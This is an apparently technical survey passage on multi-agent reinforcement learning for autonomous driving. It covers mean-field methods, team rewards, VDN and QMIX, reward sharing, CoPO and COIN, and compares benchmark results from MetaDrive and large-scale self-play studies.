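Carmona and Laurière justify replacing a finite population with a distribution by assuming that agents are interchangeable, that no single agent has much influence on another, and that the population is large. For mean-field control with finitely many states and actions and no shared random events, they cite a proof that a policy's value in the finite population differs from its mean-field value by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Other work has proved convergence for mean-field versions of Q-learning, policy gradients and actor-critic methods under further assumptions. Few results cover heterogeneous populations, and those that do typically allow only two or so distinct groups.

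The $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate reflects ordinary sampling error. Suppose every car goes with probability 0.3. Among 1,000 cars, the share that goes has a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, so the distribution predicts the actual share well. Among four cars, the standard deviation is 23 points.

Dense traffic does not fit these assumptions well. Only a handful of cars are within MFPO's 10-metre range, and they are not interchangeable, because the car directly ahead matters far more than one in the next lane. A single neighbour can also end a car's episode by crashing into it. None of the proofs above covers MFPO, which combines clipped updates, individual rewards and averages over a few changing neighbours, so the evidence for using it in driving is experimental.

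The approximation is also exact when there are only two agents. Each has a single neighbour, so the mean action is the partner's action and the deviation $\delta_k$ is zero. At the junction, MFPO's critic would receive car B's actual choice, which reduces the noise just as it does for a centralised critic that knows whether B's driver is in a hurry. A two-player experiment with a mean-field critic therefore tests a centralised critic and provides no evidence about averaging.

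## What happens when agents are rewarded for others' success?

In the routing example, a planner who minimised everyone's travel time shortened the average trip. For learning agents, the simplest way to get this effect is a team reward, which gives every agent the average (or the sum) of all the agents' rewards. With the average, each player in the textbook's Prisoner's Dilemma receives −1 if both cooperate, −2.5 if one defects and −3 if both do. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.

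### What a team reward costs

A team reward makes credit assignment harder. Suppose the rewards of 40 cars vary independently, and one car tries an action that improves its own reward and affects nobody else's. In the average of all 40 rewards, the improvement is 40 times smaller, but the random variation is only about 6 times smaller. The car therefore needs roughly 40 times as much data to detect that the action helped. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe the rest of the team reward as spurious, because it comes from teammates' behaviour that the agent cannot observe.

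Team rewards can also produce lazy agents. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two footballers who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker one with 10%, the team loses 0.2 goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting and never improves.

Other researchers use the term for different behaviour. In *SocialJax*, a set of social dilemma environments, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use it for agents that benefit from others' efforts without contributing. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) describe almost the reverse, where some agents neglect their own task and do the work that benefits the group, regardless of who else is in the group. In all three cases, the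 reward is the same whichever agent does the work, so the agents have no reason to divide it evenly.

### Dividing a team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value factorisation tries to recover individual credit from a team reward. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), the method of Sunehag and colleagues, approximate the team's action value by a sum:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{Q}_i(h_i, a_i)$$

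Each agent has a network $\tilde{Q}_i$ that receives only that agent's history and action. During training, VDN adds the networks' outputs, compares the total with a Q-learning target based on the team reward, and uses the error to adjust all the networks. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $\tilde{Q}_i$. Those choices also maximise the sum, so the agents need no central controller.

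Credit is divided among agents because some can predict a reward better than others. In the game Fetch, the team receives 3 points when either agent picks up an item and 5 when either delivers one. An agent about to deliver an item can predict the 5 points from its own history, but its partner usually cannot. Sunehag and colleagues found that each agent's learned values mostly rose before its own pickups and deliveries, although the team reward did not identify which agent had earned it.

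Across seven two-player tasks, with ten runs each, VDN performed much better than independent learners with a team reward and than a single controller for both agents. But on the Fetch map with one narrow corridor, one of the two VDN agents was still lazy when they had separate networks. Sharing parameters solved this problem, but it was a drawback in another game, where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

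A sum of the agents' individual values cannot represent an action that is valuable only in combination with another. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with an example in which agent 1 first chooses between a safe option, which always gives the team a reward of 7, and the following game.

| Agents' actions | Team reward | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
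| A, A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN's best estimate for this game is 6.51, so its agents take the safe 7. QMIX learns the correct values and earns 8. Its more general form, as *Weighted QMIX* (2020) writes it, is

$$Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial f_s}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The function $f_s$ is a mixing network that combines the agents' values. The condition on the right makes it monotonic, so raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. QMIX enforces this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network. Separate networks compute those weights from the full state, so the same individual values can combine differently in different states.

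Monotonic mixing guarantees that the joint action with the highest team value consists of each agent's own highest-valued action, a property that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls individual-global-max. But QMIX cannot exactly represent games where an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same moment. The junction is such a game, even with a team reward. If both cars receive the average of their rewards, each gets −10 when both go, 2 when one goes and 0 when both yield. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, VDN's closest fit to these values is −6.5, −1.5 and 3.5. QMIX gets much closer, with −10, 1.33 and 1.33. With both methods, each car's own value is higher for Yield, so both yield and earn 0 instead of 2.

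Both methods also require a team reward. Their training target contains a single reward, and $Q_{tot}$ estimates one return that all agents are trained to maximise. The individual parts of $Q_{tot}$ do not estimate any agent's own return, which is why Rashid and colleagues note that they are strictly "utility functions" rather than value functions. If the cars at the junction have separate rewards, each gets a higher reward by going first, so no joint action is best for both.

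A researcher can still add up the agents' separate rewards and train VDN on the total, but this changes the agents' objective as well as the algorithm. Guo and colleagues report that VDN outperformed IPPO trained on individual rewards in several social dilemmas. VDN's better results may come from the team reward, the factorisation or both.

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to keep individual goals while using QMIX for credit assignment. They noticed that the value of a mixed reward is the same mixture of two separate values:

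$$V_i^{\oplus}(s) = (1-\lambda)\,V_i(s) + \lambda\,V^{SW}(s)$$

Here $V_i$ is the return from the agent's own reward, and $V^{SW}$ is the return from the combined reward of all agents. The same identity holds for action values and advantages. Ivanov and colleagues therefore train the selfish part independently and the social part with QMIX, and combine them only when an agent chooses its action. (Their actor-critic version uses COMA for the social part.)

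### Reward exchange

Agents can also share part of their rewards directly. In reward exchange, each agent keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then receives

$$U_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Each agent receives its individual reward when $s = 1$ and the team average when $s = 1/n$. The total reward stays the same because the other agents receive whatever one agent gives away.

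The weight that a given $s$ puts on another agent's reward depends on the size of the group. If each agent keeps two thirds of its own reward, another agent's point is worth half as much to it as its own in a group of two, but only a twelfth as much in a group of seven. Guo and colleagues therefore set this ratio, $(1-s)/(s(n-1))$, which runs from 0 for individual reward to 1 for team reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether cooperating is better depends on $s$, the share of its own reward that each player keeps. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns −1 and defecting earns $-5(1-s)$, so cooperating is better when $s$ is below 4/5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns $-5s$ and defecting earns −3, so $s$ must be below 3/5. When each player gives away between 20% and 40% of its reward, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and independent learners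 may end up at either. When each gives away more than 40%, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Willis, Du and colleagues call this limit of 60% the game's symmetrical self-interest level in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). It is the largest share that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice whatever the others do. They found that similar-looking games can have very different levels. In some, players need not give away more as the group grows, while in others a large group must share almost everything. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps, where the level lies between $1/n$ and 1.

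### Social value orientation

Social value orientation is a psychological term for a person's preferences about dividing resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes four types. Individualistic people maximise their own outcome, prosocial people maximise the group's, altruistic people maximise other people's, and competitive people maximise their lead over others.

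McKee and colleagues expressed this preference as an angle. If $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, the observed reward angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

and an agent with the target angle $\theta^{SVO}$ maximises

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{SVO} - \theta\rvert$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the preference. The target is 0° for an individualistic agent, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruistic one.

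This formula behaves differently from a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose a prosocial agent and its partner both receive 1, so the angle is 45°. If the partner's reward rises to 3, the angle becomes 72° and the prosocial agent's utility falls, although neither agent's reward has fallen. Under reward exchange, its utility would rise. The angle also depends only on the ratio of the rewards, so rewards of 10 and 10 satisfy the preference no better than 1 and 1. Only the term for the agent's own reward favours the larger amounts.

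### How CoPO works

CoPO uses an angle too, but as a way of weighting two rewards. Peng and colleagues first define the neighbourhood reward $r^N_{i,t}$ as the average reward of the cars within 10 metres of car $i$. The car's training reward is then

$$r^C_{i,t} = \cos(\varphi)\,r_{i,t} + \sin(\varphi)\,r^N_{i,t}$$

At 0° only the car's own reward counts, and at 90° only the neighbourhood's. A negative angle would reward the car for its neighbours' failures. Peng and colleagues call 90° altruistic, but their formula includes a car in its own neighbourhood because its distance from itself is zero. With one other car nearby, 90° therefore gives the pair a team reward, and a car with no others nearby still receives only its own reward.

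In a preliminary experiment on a simplified roundabout, Peng and colleagues gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° and included the angle in its observation. They then tested the trained cars with the same fixed angle for all of them, and the success rate peaked at a particular angle. Finding that angle by trial and error for every road layout would be laborious, so CoPO learns it during training.

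#### Two advantages in one update

CoPO has one critic for the car's own future reward and another for the neighbourhood's. Each produces an advantage, and the policy update uses their mixture:

$$A^C_i = \cos(\varphi)\,A^I_i + \sin(\varphi)\,A^N_i$$

Suppose each car at the junction goes half the time, so both critics predict −1.5. If car A goes and B yields, A's own advantage is 4.5 and the neighbourhood's is 3.5. If A yields and B goes, they are 2.5 and 3.5. At 0°, A's advantage is therefore 2 points higher when it goes first than when it goes second. At 45°, the mixed advantages are about 5.7 and 4.2, and the gap shrinks to about 1.4, while at 90° it is zero.

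A single critic trained on the mixed reward would give the same result on average, by the identity that Ivanov and colleagues use. With two separate critics, neither target contains the angle $\varphi$, so CoPO can change it without retraining them.

The policy update uses PPO's clipped objective with $A^C_i$ in place of the usual advantage. All cars share one policy network. In the published algorithm, this network receives only the local observation, so a car's angle affects what the network learns from that car's experience but not how the car drives at that moment.

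#### Learning the angle

The cars do not all have the same $\varphi$. Each new car draws its angle from a normal distribution with mean $\varphi_\mu$ and standard deviation $\varphi_\sigma$, and CoPO adjusts these two numbers to increase the total reward of all the cars. One iteration, according to Peng and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. The cars drive for 1,024 steps. CoPO stores each car's observations, actions and own reward, along with the rewards of its neighbourhood and of the whole population.
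2. In five passes over these data, CoPO updates the policy with the mixed advantage. It also updates the two critics and a third one, which predicts the population's average reward.
3. In five more passes, it updates $\varphi_\mu$ and $\varphi_\sigma$.

The third step needs an estimate of how the angle affects the population's reward, although the angle only acts through the policy update. Let $\theta^{old}$ and $\theta^{new}$ be the policy's weights before and after that update, $J^G$ the population's reward, and $\Phi$ the pair $(\varphi_\mu, \varphi_\sigma)$. The chain rule gives

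$$\nabla_\Phi J^G = \nabla_{\theta^{new}} J^G \cdot \nabla_\Phi \theta^{new}$$

This is a meta-gradient, meaning a gradient for a setting of the learning process. The first factor gives the direction in which the policy should change to help the population. The second gives the change in the policy update that a slightly different angle would have caused. For a small learning rate $\alpha$, it is approximately

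$$\nabla_\Phi \theta^{new} \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^{old}} \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i)\,\nabla_\Phi A^C_i\right]$$

The slope of $A^C_i$ with respect to the angle is $-\sin(\varphi)A^I_i + \cos(\varphi)A^N_i$, which at 0° is $A^N_i$, so raising the angle from 0° adds some of the neighbourhood's advantage to the update. $\varphi_\mu$ increases if this addition moves the policy in a direction that also raises the population's reward, and decreases if it moves the policy the other way.

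Cars enter and leave during an episode, and a car provides no data while it is absent. Peng and colleagues therefore assign each car, at every step, the average reward of all cars then on the road. If three cars receive 1, 2 and 6, each is assigned 3, and the sum is still 9. They prove that the total is at its maximum if every car maximises its assigned reward. The result depends on all the cars reaching their maximum together. An improvement for one car need not improve the total. For example, a car that stays on the road longer may collect more of these averages while delaying others.

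During training, the mean angle rose gradually from 0° in all five environments, at different speeds, and stayed well short of 90°. The spread of angles also narrowed. The cars therefore remained mainly self-interested but gave some weight to their neighbours' rewards.

### The junction with mixed rewards

Suppose the two cars share a policy, have identical observations and use the same angle. If the other car goes with probability $q$, the advantage of going over yielding under CoPO's reward is

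$$3\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi - 14(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)\,q$$

The cars settle where this is zero, at

$$q = \frac{3\cos\varphi + 2\sin\varphi}{14(\cos\varphi + \sin\varphi)}$$

The table compares three angles with a convention, such as giving way to the right, for cars that can tell which of them has priority. It uses the junction game's original rewards.

| | Each car goes | Both go (crash) | Both yield | Average reward per car |
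|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3/14 | 4.6% | 61.7% | 0.21 |
| 45° | 5/28 | 3.2% | 67.5% | 0.27 |
| 90° | 1/7 | 2.0% | 73.5% | 0.29 |
| Convention, any of these angles | One car only | 0% | 0% | 2 |

Mixing the rewards more than halves the crashes, but only because both cars go less often. At 90°, neither car moves in nearly three quarters of meetings. When both cars go with the same probability $q$, their average reward is $4q - 14q^2$, which is highest at $q = 1/7$, the probability they use at 90°. A meta-gradient that raised the angle to 90° would therefore still leave the cars with about a seventh of the reward that a convention gives them.

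A convention works at all three angles because each car does better by yielding when the other goes and going when the other yields. Reward mixing does not create the convention, since it gives neither car a way to tell which should go first. In a richer simulation, a less aggressive policy may give cars more time to react to each other's movements and sort out an order, which is impossible in the one-step junction game.

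The results also depend on whether a car belongs to its own neighbourhood. If the code excludes the car itself, the cars go with probability 1/7 at 45° and 1/14 at 90°. Crashes at 90° then fall to 0.5%, but the cars yield so often that their average reward drops back to 0.21, the same as for selfish cars. The best angle in this version is 45°. A learned or recommended angle therefore means little unless the researchers state which definition their code uses.

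### Which part of CoPO helps?

Peng and colleagues tested three simpler rewards. They trained IPPO on the average reward of all cars and, separately, on the neighbourhood reward. They also tested CoPO's mixture with angles drawn from a fixed, narrow distribution around 0 instead of a learned one. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

| Training reward | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking Lot |
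|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all cars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbourhood only | 65.70 | 66.83 | 57.30 | 71.62 | 6.34 |
| Mixture, angles fixed near 0 | 62.38 | 70.23 | 60.47 | 71.29 | 59.14 |

Full CoPO scored between 65% and 86%, and did better than all three in every environment.

The complete failure of the global average fits the calculation for 40 cars, although Parking Lot started with only 10. CoPO successfully uses the same average to set the angle, probably because it has to learn only two numbers from it, using data from every car, whereas IPPO had to learn a whole driving policy.

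Training IPPO on the neighbourhood reward isolates the effect of the reward, because the algorithm and the critic's input stay the same. This variant beat IPPO with individual rewards only in Intersection, where cars must often work out who goes first. It did worse in the other four environments, and in Parking Lot almost no car succeeded. Peng and colleagues attribute CoPO's lead over this variant to the way CoPO balances individual and neighbourhood rewards, but they did not investigate why the variant did so badly in Parking Lot. Perhaps cars there kept waiting for one another, like the fully cooperative car at the crossroads that Ivanov and colleagues describe.

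The third variant is meant to show that learning the angle matters. Since its angles stay close to 0, it mainly shows that a nearly selfish mixture does worse than a more social one. A stronger test would fix the angle at the value CoPO eventually learned. If this did equally well, the meta-gradient would save searching for a good angle but would not otherwise improve the driving.

The third variant's result in Tollgate is also odd. Its angles are close to 0° and IPPO corresponds to an angle of exactly 0°, yet the variant scored 60.47% and IPPO scored 82.90%. The variant's score matches IPPO's score in Intersection to two decimal places, so it may be a copying error.

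### When the agents have different owners

Peng and colleagues built CoPO to simulate traffic. In a simulation, one designer trains every car and can choose whichever reward produces useful traffic, because no real passenger arrives late as a result. That choice is harder to justify if the cars belong to different people or companies, since each owner wants their car to serve its own passengers.

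Willis and colleagues object that extra rewards for helping others are often part of an agent's training but not of the game itself, so a self-interested owner may have no reason to adopt them. Suppose every car at the junction has learned from a team reward to go with probability 1/7, and one owner then introduces a car that always goes. The new car earns 1.14 per meeting, while the cars it meets earn −0.57 instead of the 0.29 they earn when they meet each other. Crashes in these meetings rise from 2% to 14%. Owners who expect this may refuse to train their cars on a team reward, even if they would all benefit from a general agreement to do so.

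Willis and colleagues propose that agents sign a contract before the game to transfer fixed proportions of their actual rewards to one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each agree to give away slightly more than 40% will both choose to cooperate. The transfers cancel out, so each player receives −1 instead of the −3 from mutual defection, which gives selfish players a reason to sign. Because the contract covers only the rewards, it doesn't need to specify an action for every situation.

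The contract must be binding, however, or a player could sign it, benefit from the other's cooperation and keep its whole reward. Willis and colleagues don't specify how to enforce the contract, but mention reputation and legal contracts as possibilities. In traffic, passengers cannot hand over the minutes they save, so owners would need to agree on a payment instead.

A reward that helps the group can still leave some members badly off. CoPO's global objective adds up all the rewards, so its value is the same whether cars take turns at a junction or the same car always goes first. Ivanov and colleagues found that fully social agents sometimes concentrated all of an environment's rewards in one agent, while agents that gave some weight to their own reward did not. McKee and colleagues also found high but very unequal returns in groups of only altruistic agents.

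One remedy is to maximise the reward of the worst-off agent, but the effect depends on whether the minimum is taken at each step or over long-run returns. If the two cars alternate, the worse-off car receives 1 at every meeting, so a per-step minimum does not reward taking turns. Each car averages 2 over many meetings, so a long-run minimum does favour alternation. Ivanov and colleagues therefore recommend the long-run version. An average success rate does not show differences between agents' rewards, so a comparison that involves several owners should also report what each owner's agents earned under their original rewards.

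## Which baselines coordinate and avoid crashes in dense traffic?

In the junction game, two cars each make a single choice. Cars in real traffic steer and brake continuously among dozens of others, so they can also creep forward, swerve or wait for a gap. The open-source driving simulator MetaDrive is closer to real traffic, and two studies five years apart have used it to compare IPPO, MFPO and CoPO.

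### Five environments and one reward

Peng and colleagues built five environments in MetaDrive for the 2021 study that introduced CoPO.

| Environment | Cars at the start | What the cars have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 40 | Merge into and leave a two-lane circle with four entrances |
| Intersection | 30 | Cross, turn and make U-turns at a four-way junction without traffic lights |
| Tollgate | 40 | Queue for a booth and stop in it for three seconds |
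| Bottleneck | 20 | Merge where the road narrows |
| Parking Lot | 10 | Manoeuvre around eight parking spaces, reversing if necessary |

Each car has a random destination. Its trip ends when it arrives, crashes or leaves the road, and a new car immediately enters. The old car stays in place for two seconds, and any car that hits it also crashes, so one accident can cause several more.

The cars' individual reward is mainly for making progress. *COIN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study on three of the same roads, gives the details. At each step, a car receives the distance it has moved along its lane plus a small bonus for speed. It also receives 10 for arriving and −5 for crashing or leaving the road. With distances in metres, the crash penalty cancels only five metres of progress. A car that crashes loses more by missing the reward it would have earned on the rest of its trip.

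An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of traffic. The two studies measure the results as follows:

- The success rate is the share of an episode's cars that reach their destinations.
- The collision rate is the share that collide with other vehicles, and the off-road rate is the share that leave the road.
- The safety count is the total number of crashes and off-road exits in the episode. Zhang and colleagues put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher is better.
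- Efficiency is the number of arrivals minus the number of failures, divided by the length of the episode. Zhang and colleagues leave out the division, so an efficiency of 43 means 43 more arrivals than failures.

Other driving studies define some of these terms differently. *IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026) defines the collision rate as the share of episodes with at least one collision, which tends to rise with the number of cars even if each car drives as safely as before. At the intersection in that study, an older method called IC3Net had a collision rate of 0% with two cars and 15.4% with ten. If cars crashed independently of one another, a risk of 1.7% per car would produce the 15.4% rate.

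### The 2021 results

Peng and colleagues trained each method eight times, with different random seeds, for about a million steps. That is 55 hours of traffic, or more than 2,000 hours of driving summed over 40 cars. The table gives the average success rates (%).

| Method | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking Lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 70.81 | 60.47 | 82.90 | 72.43 | 61.05 |
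| MFPO | 64.27 | 67.74 | 81.05 | 67.40 | 53.96 |
| IPPO with a curriculum | 65.48 | 62.03 | 73.72 | 68.81 | 60.62 |
| CoPO | 73.67 | 78.97 | 86.13 | 79.68 | 65.04 |

CoPO had the highest success rate in every environment, but it led IPPO by only 3 to 7 points in most of them. The lead was large only in Intersection, at 18.5 points. In the trajectories recorded there, cars trained with the other methods tended to drive straight into the middle, where they crashed or blocked one another. CoPO's cars more often queued and gave way, even though they could not communicate, but they still sometimes cut in.

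The curriculum started training with a quarter of the cars and added the rest in stages. It did slightly better than plain IPPO in Intersection and worse in the other four environments, so gradually increasing the traffic did not solve the coordination problem.

MFPO's success rate was 7 points higher than IPPO's in Intersection and 2 to 7 points lower elsewhere. Peng and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the constant turnover of neighbours and to the larger number of inputs to MFPO's critic, which they think made it learn more slowly in most environments.

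CoPO also did worse with centralised critics, although its reward stayed the same. Peng and colleagues again attribute this to the changing neighbours. Both tests suggest that CoPO's advantage came from its reward rather than its critics.

### The 2026 rerun

Zhang and colleagues reran the PPO-based methods with the official CoPO code and its original settings. They added three TD3-based methods and CPPO, which is IPPO with a critic that combines information from all the cars. They trained every method with eight seeds and tested each policy on 20 new episodes. All figures are percentages.

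| Method | Intersection: success | Intersection: collision | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: collision | Bottleneck: success | Bottleneck: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 69.96 | 18.00 | 66.99 | 10.52 | 71.46 | 11.10 |
| MFPO | 69.95 | 19.08 | 66.95 | 13.32 | 66.71 | 14.90 |
| CPPO | 65.68 | 24.39 | 71.57 | 20.20 | 70.08 | 14.16 |
| CoPO | 75.20 | 16.35 | 69.03 | 11.82 | 70.61 | 10.57 |
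| Independent TD3 | 72.66 | 21.82 | 81.12 | 12.14 | 87.87 | 6.63 |
| TraCo | 73.08 | 19.21 | 72.10 | 13.94 | 86.44 | 6.12 |
| COIN | 88.78 | 3.94 | 90.68 | 3.22 | 96.33 | 1.57 |

CoPO's lead over IPPO in Intersection shrank from 18.5 points to 5.2, mostly because IPPO did much better than in 2021. In Bottleneck, CoPO went from 7 points ahead to slightly behind. MFPO lost its earlier advantage in Intersection. It matched IPPO's success rate there and in Roundabout, fell behind in Bottleneck, and had more collisions on all three roads.

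The simulator, MetaDrive, may explain part of the change. In *Code for Coordinated Policy Optimization*, decisionforce's official release of the CoPO code, Peng and colleagues warn that their agents' performance varies greatly with changes to MetaDrive, and they published updated results in October 2022. The release calls its MFPO script "ccppo", which is easy to confuse with CPPO. It is also unclear how dense the traffic was in Bottleneck, because Zhang and colleagues give 15 starting cars in their description of the road and 20 in their table of results.

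These scores depend heavily on traffic density. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAPPO's success rate in MetaDrive's Intersection was 98.5% with four cars and 97.7% with eight, but only 33.5% with 48, where results also varied widely between runs. A MAPPO score from an eight-car junction is therefore not comparable with CPPO's 65.68% with 30 cars.

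### More arrivals and more crashes

In Roundabout, CPPO had a higher success rate than IPPO but nearly twice its collision rate. Both rates can be higher because some cars neither arrive nor fail. The table shows the outcomes per 100 cars, with the last column calculated from the other three.

| Method | Arrived | Collided | Left the road | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 67.0 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 14.7 |
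| CoPO | 69.0 | 11.8 | 5.2 | 14.0 |
| CPPO | 71.6 | 20.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Independent TD3 | 81.1 | 12.1 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| COIN | 90.7 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 0.7 |

The cars in the last column were presumably still on the road when the episode ended. They made up about 15 in every 100 cars with IPPO and about one with CPPO. Switching from IPPO to CPPO raised arrivals by fewer than five per 100 cars and collisions by almost ten. CPPO therefore seems to have kept the traffic moving without making it any safer.

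This trade is bad for passengers, but the training reward barely discourages it. A car that waits until the episode ends gets no reward for the distance it has not covered, while one that pushes in and crashes loses only 5 and keeps the reward for its progress up to that point. Judged only by success rates, the centralised critic would appear to have improved the driving.

The safety count can also mislead, because it measures accidents at the junction in a given time and so grows with the number of cars that pass through. The risk to each car in Intersection was similar for independent TD3 and IPPO, with about 27% and 26% of cars crashing or leaving the road. TD3 still had 37 failures per episode to IPPO's 23, because its cars finished sooner and more new ones entered. Adding the failures to the efficiency gives 97 arrivals for TD3 and 66 for IPPO.

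### Independent TD3 against IPPO

Independent TD3 uses the same reward as IPPO and gives its critic the same information, so the two differ only in the learning algorithm. TD3 had the higher success rate on all three roads, by 3 points in Intersection, 14 in Roundabout and 16 in Bottleneck. It collided more often than IPPO in Intersection and Roundabout, and less often in Bottleneck.

In Bottleneck, much of the improvement had little to do with coordination. IPPO's cars left the road more often than they hit one another, with an off-road rate of 17.7%. TD3 cut this rate to 5.8%. Some cars may have swerved off the road to avoid others, but a high off-road rate mostly suggests that the policy has not yet learned to steer well.

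TD3 may learn more from the same amount of driving because its replay buffer lets it reuse old experience. In COIN's published algorithm, which is also based on TD3, the networks update once per car at every step, so 30 cars produce 30,000 updates in 1,000 steps. IPPO, with the CoPO settings, makes about 300 in a similar period. If independent TD3 follows the same schedule as COIN, it makes about a hundred times as many updates as IPPO. Old data should also hinder TD3's learning, because the other cars' behaviour has since changed, but on these roads the benefit of reuse was apparently larger.

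The result also weakens the case for methods that have been compared only with IPPO. TraCo, a 2023 method based on TD3, adds attention to nearby cars and a counterfactual estimate of each car's effect on its neighbours. Its success rate was higher than IPPO's in every environment. Compared with independent TD3, its success rate was less than half a point higher in Intersection, slightly lower in Bottleneck and 9 points lower in Roundabout.

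### What COIN adds

COIN changes both the reward and the critic. Each car learns a value for its own reward from its own observation, while a centralised critic estimates a second value for the average reward of all the cars on the road. The policy maximises the sum of the two. When Peng and colleagues trained IPPO on that average alone, no car arrived. In COIN, each car still learns to drive from its individual reward.

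The centralised critic has a network that learns to predict how another car will affect this car's next observation and reward. It also has an attention network, which weighs all the cars on the road by their importance to the estimate. Attention does not depend on the order of the cars or require a fixed number of them, so it avoids some of the problems that Peng and colleagues had with lists of neighbours.

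Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without these parts. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Intersection: success | Intersection: collision | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent TD3 | 72.66 | 21.82 | 81.12 | 12.14 |
| COIN without either part | 67.56 | 22.74 | 80.09 | 8.18 |
| COIN without attention | 81.91 | 11.29 | 86.33 | 6.06 |
| COIN without the prediction network | 84.70 | 6.01 | 83.51 | 4.36 |
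| Full COIN | 88.78 | 3.94 | 90.68 | 3.22 |

The version of COIN without either part still trains on the average reward and has a centralised critic, but its success rate was no better than independent TD3's. Most of COIN's advantage therefore comes from the design of the critic. It is unclear whether the average reward is necessary, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the full critic with individual rewards only.

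Limiting attention to cars within 40 metres reduced the success rate in Intersection from 88.78% to 83.30%. Distant cars matter there because a queue can spread back from the junction. The extra information helped here, but Peng and colleagues found the opposite when they gave CoPO's critics more information. Their result may therefore reflect how they combined the information rather than centralised critics in general.

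Zhang and colleagues also credit COIN's success to a counterfactual baseline, which estimates the average reward without using the car's own action, but the published update rule does not support this. COMA's baseline reduces noise because the advantage multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability. COIN, like MADDPG, instead follows the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the car's action. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on that action leaves the slope unchanged, so it has no direct effect on the policy.

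COIN had the highest success rate and the lowest collision rate on all three roads, but it did not always move the most traffic. In Intersection, about 75 of its cars arrived per episode and 7 failed, compared with 97 arrivals and 37 failures for independent TD3. COIN's cars took longer to complete their trips there but crashed far less often. COIN without attention was also quicker than full COIN in Intersection, with about 90 arrivals but 19 failures.

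### Self-play with billions of steps

All the MetaDrive results come from about a million steps of traffic. Since 2025, researchers have trained driving policies on far more experience using self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines the usual form for driving, in which every car acts on its own observation using one shared policy trained with PPO. If each car has its own reward and the critic takes only local input, this is equivalent to IPPO with parameter sharing.

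Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used this combination in GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes at once on a graphics processor (GPU). Their scenes start from recordings of real streets and last nine seconds. A car receives a reward of 1 for reaching the recorded driver's final position and loses 0.75 for a collision or touching the edge of the road. The policy and critic together have only about 50,000 weights.

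*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trains a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians share each simulated world, and one network controls them all. Each agent maximises its own reward and gets none for others' success. The weights on goals, collisions, traffic rules and comfort vary randomly between agents, and each agent observes only its own weights, so the policy has to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which is which.

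In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also discard up to 80% of PPO's samples, those with the smallest advantages, and train on the rest. Most driving is routine, so the critic predicts it well and the advantages are close to zero.

| | CoPO study (2021) | GPUDrive study | Gigaflow study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting each agent separately | About 40 million with 40 cars | 2 billion | Over 1 trillion |
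| Total driving time | Over 2,000 hours | About 56,000 hours | 9,500 years |
| Hardware and time | A quarter of one GPU per run | One GPU for 24 hours | Eight GPUs for under 10 days |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues estimate a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run of 1.6 billion kilometres below $8,000. Simulation has since become cheaper. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports training runs of 1.5 billion steps in about nine hours on one modest GPU, with 32 cars per scene.

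### How often these policies crash

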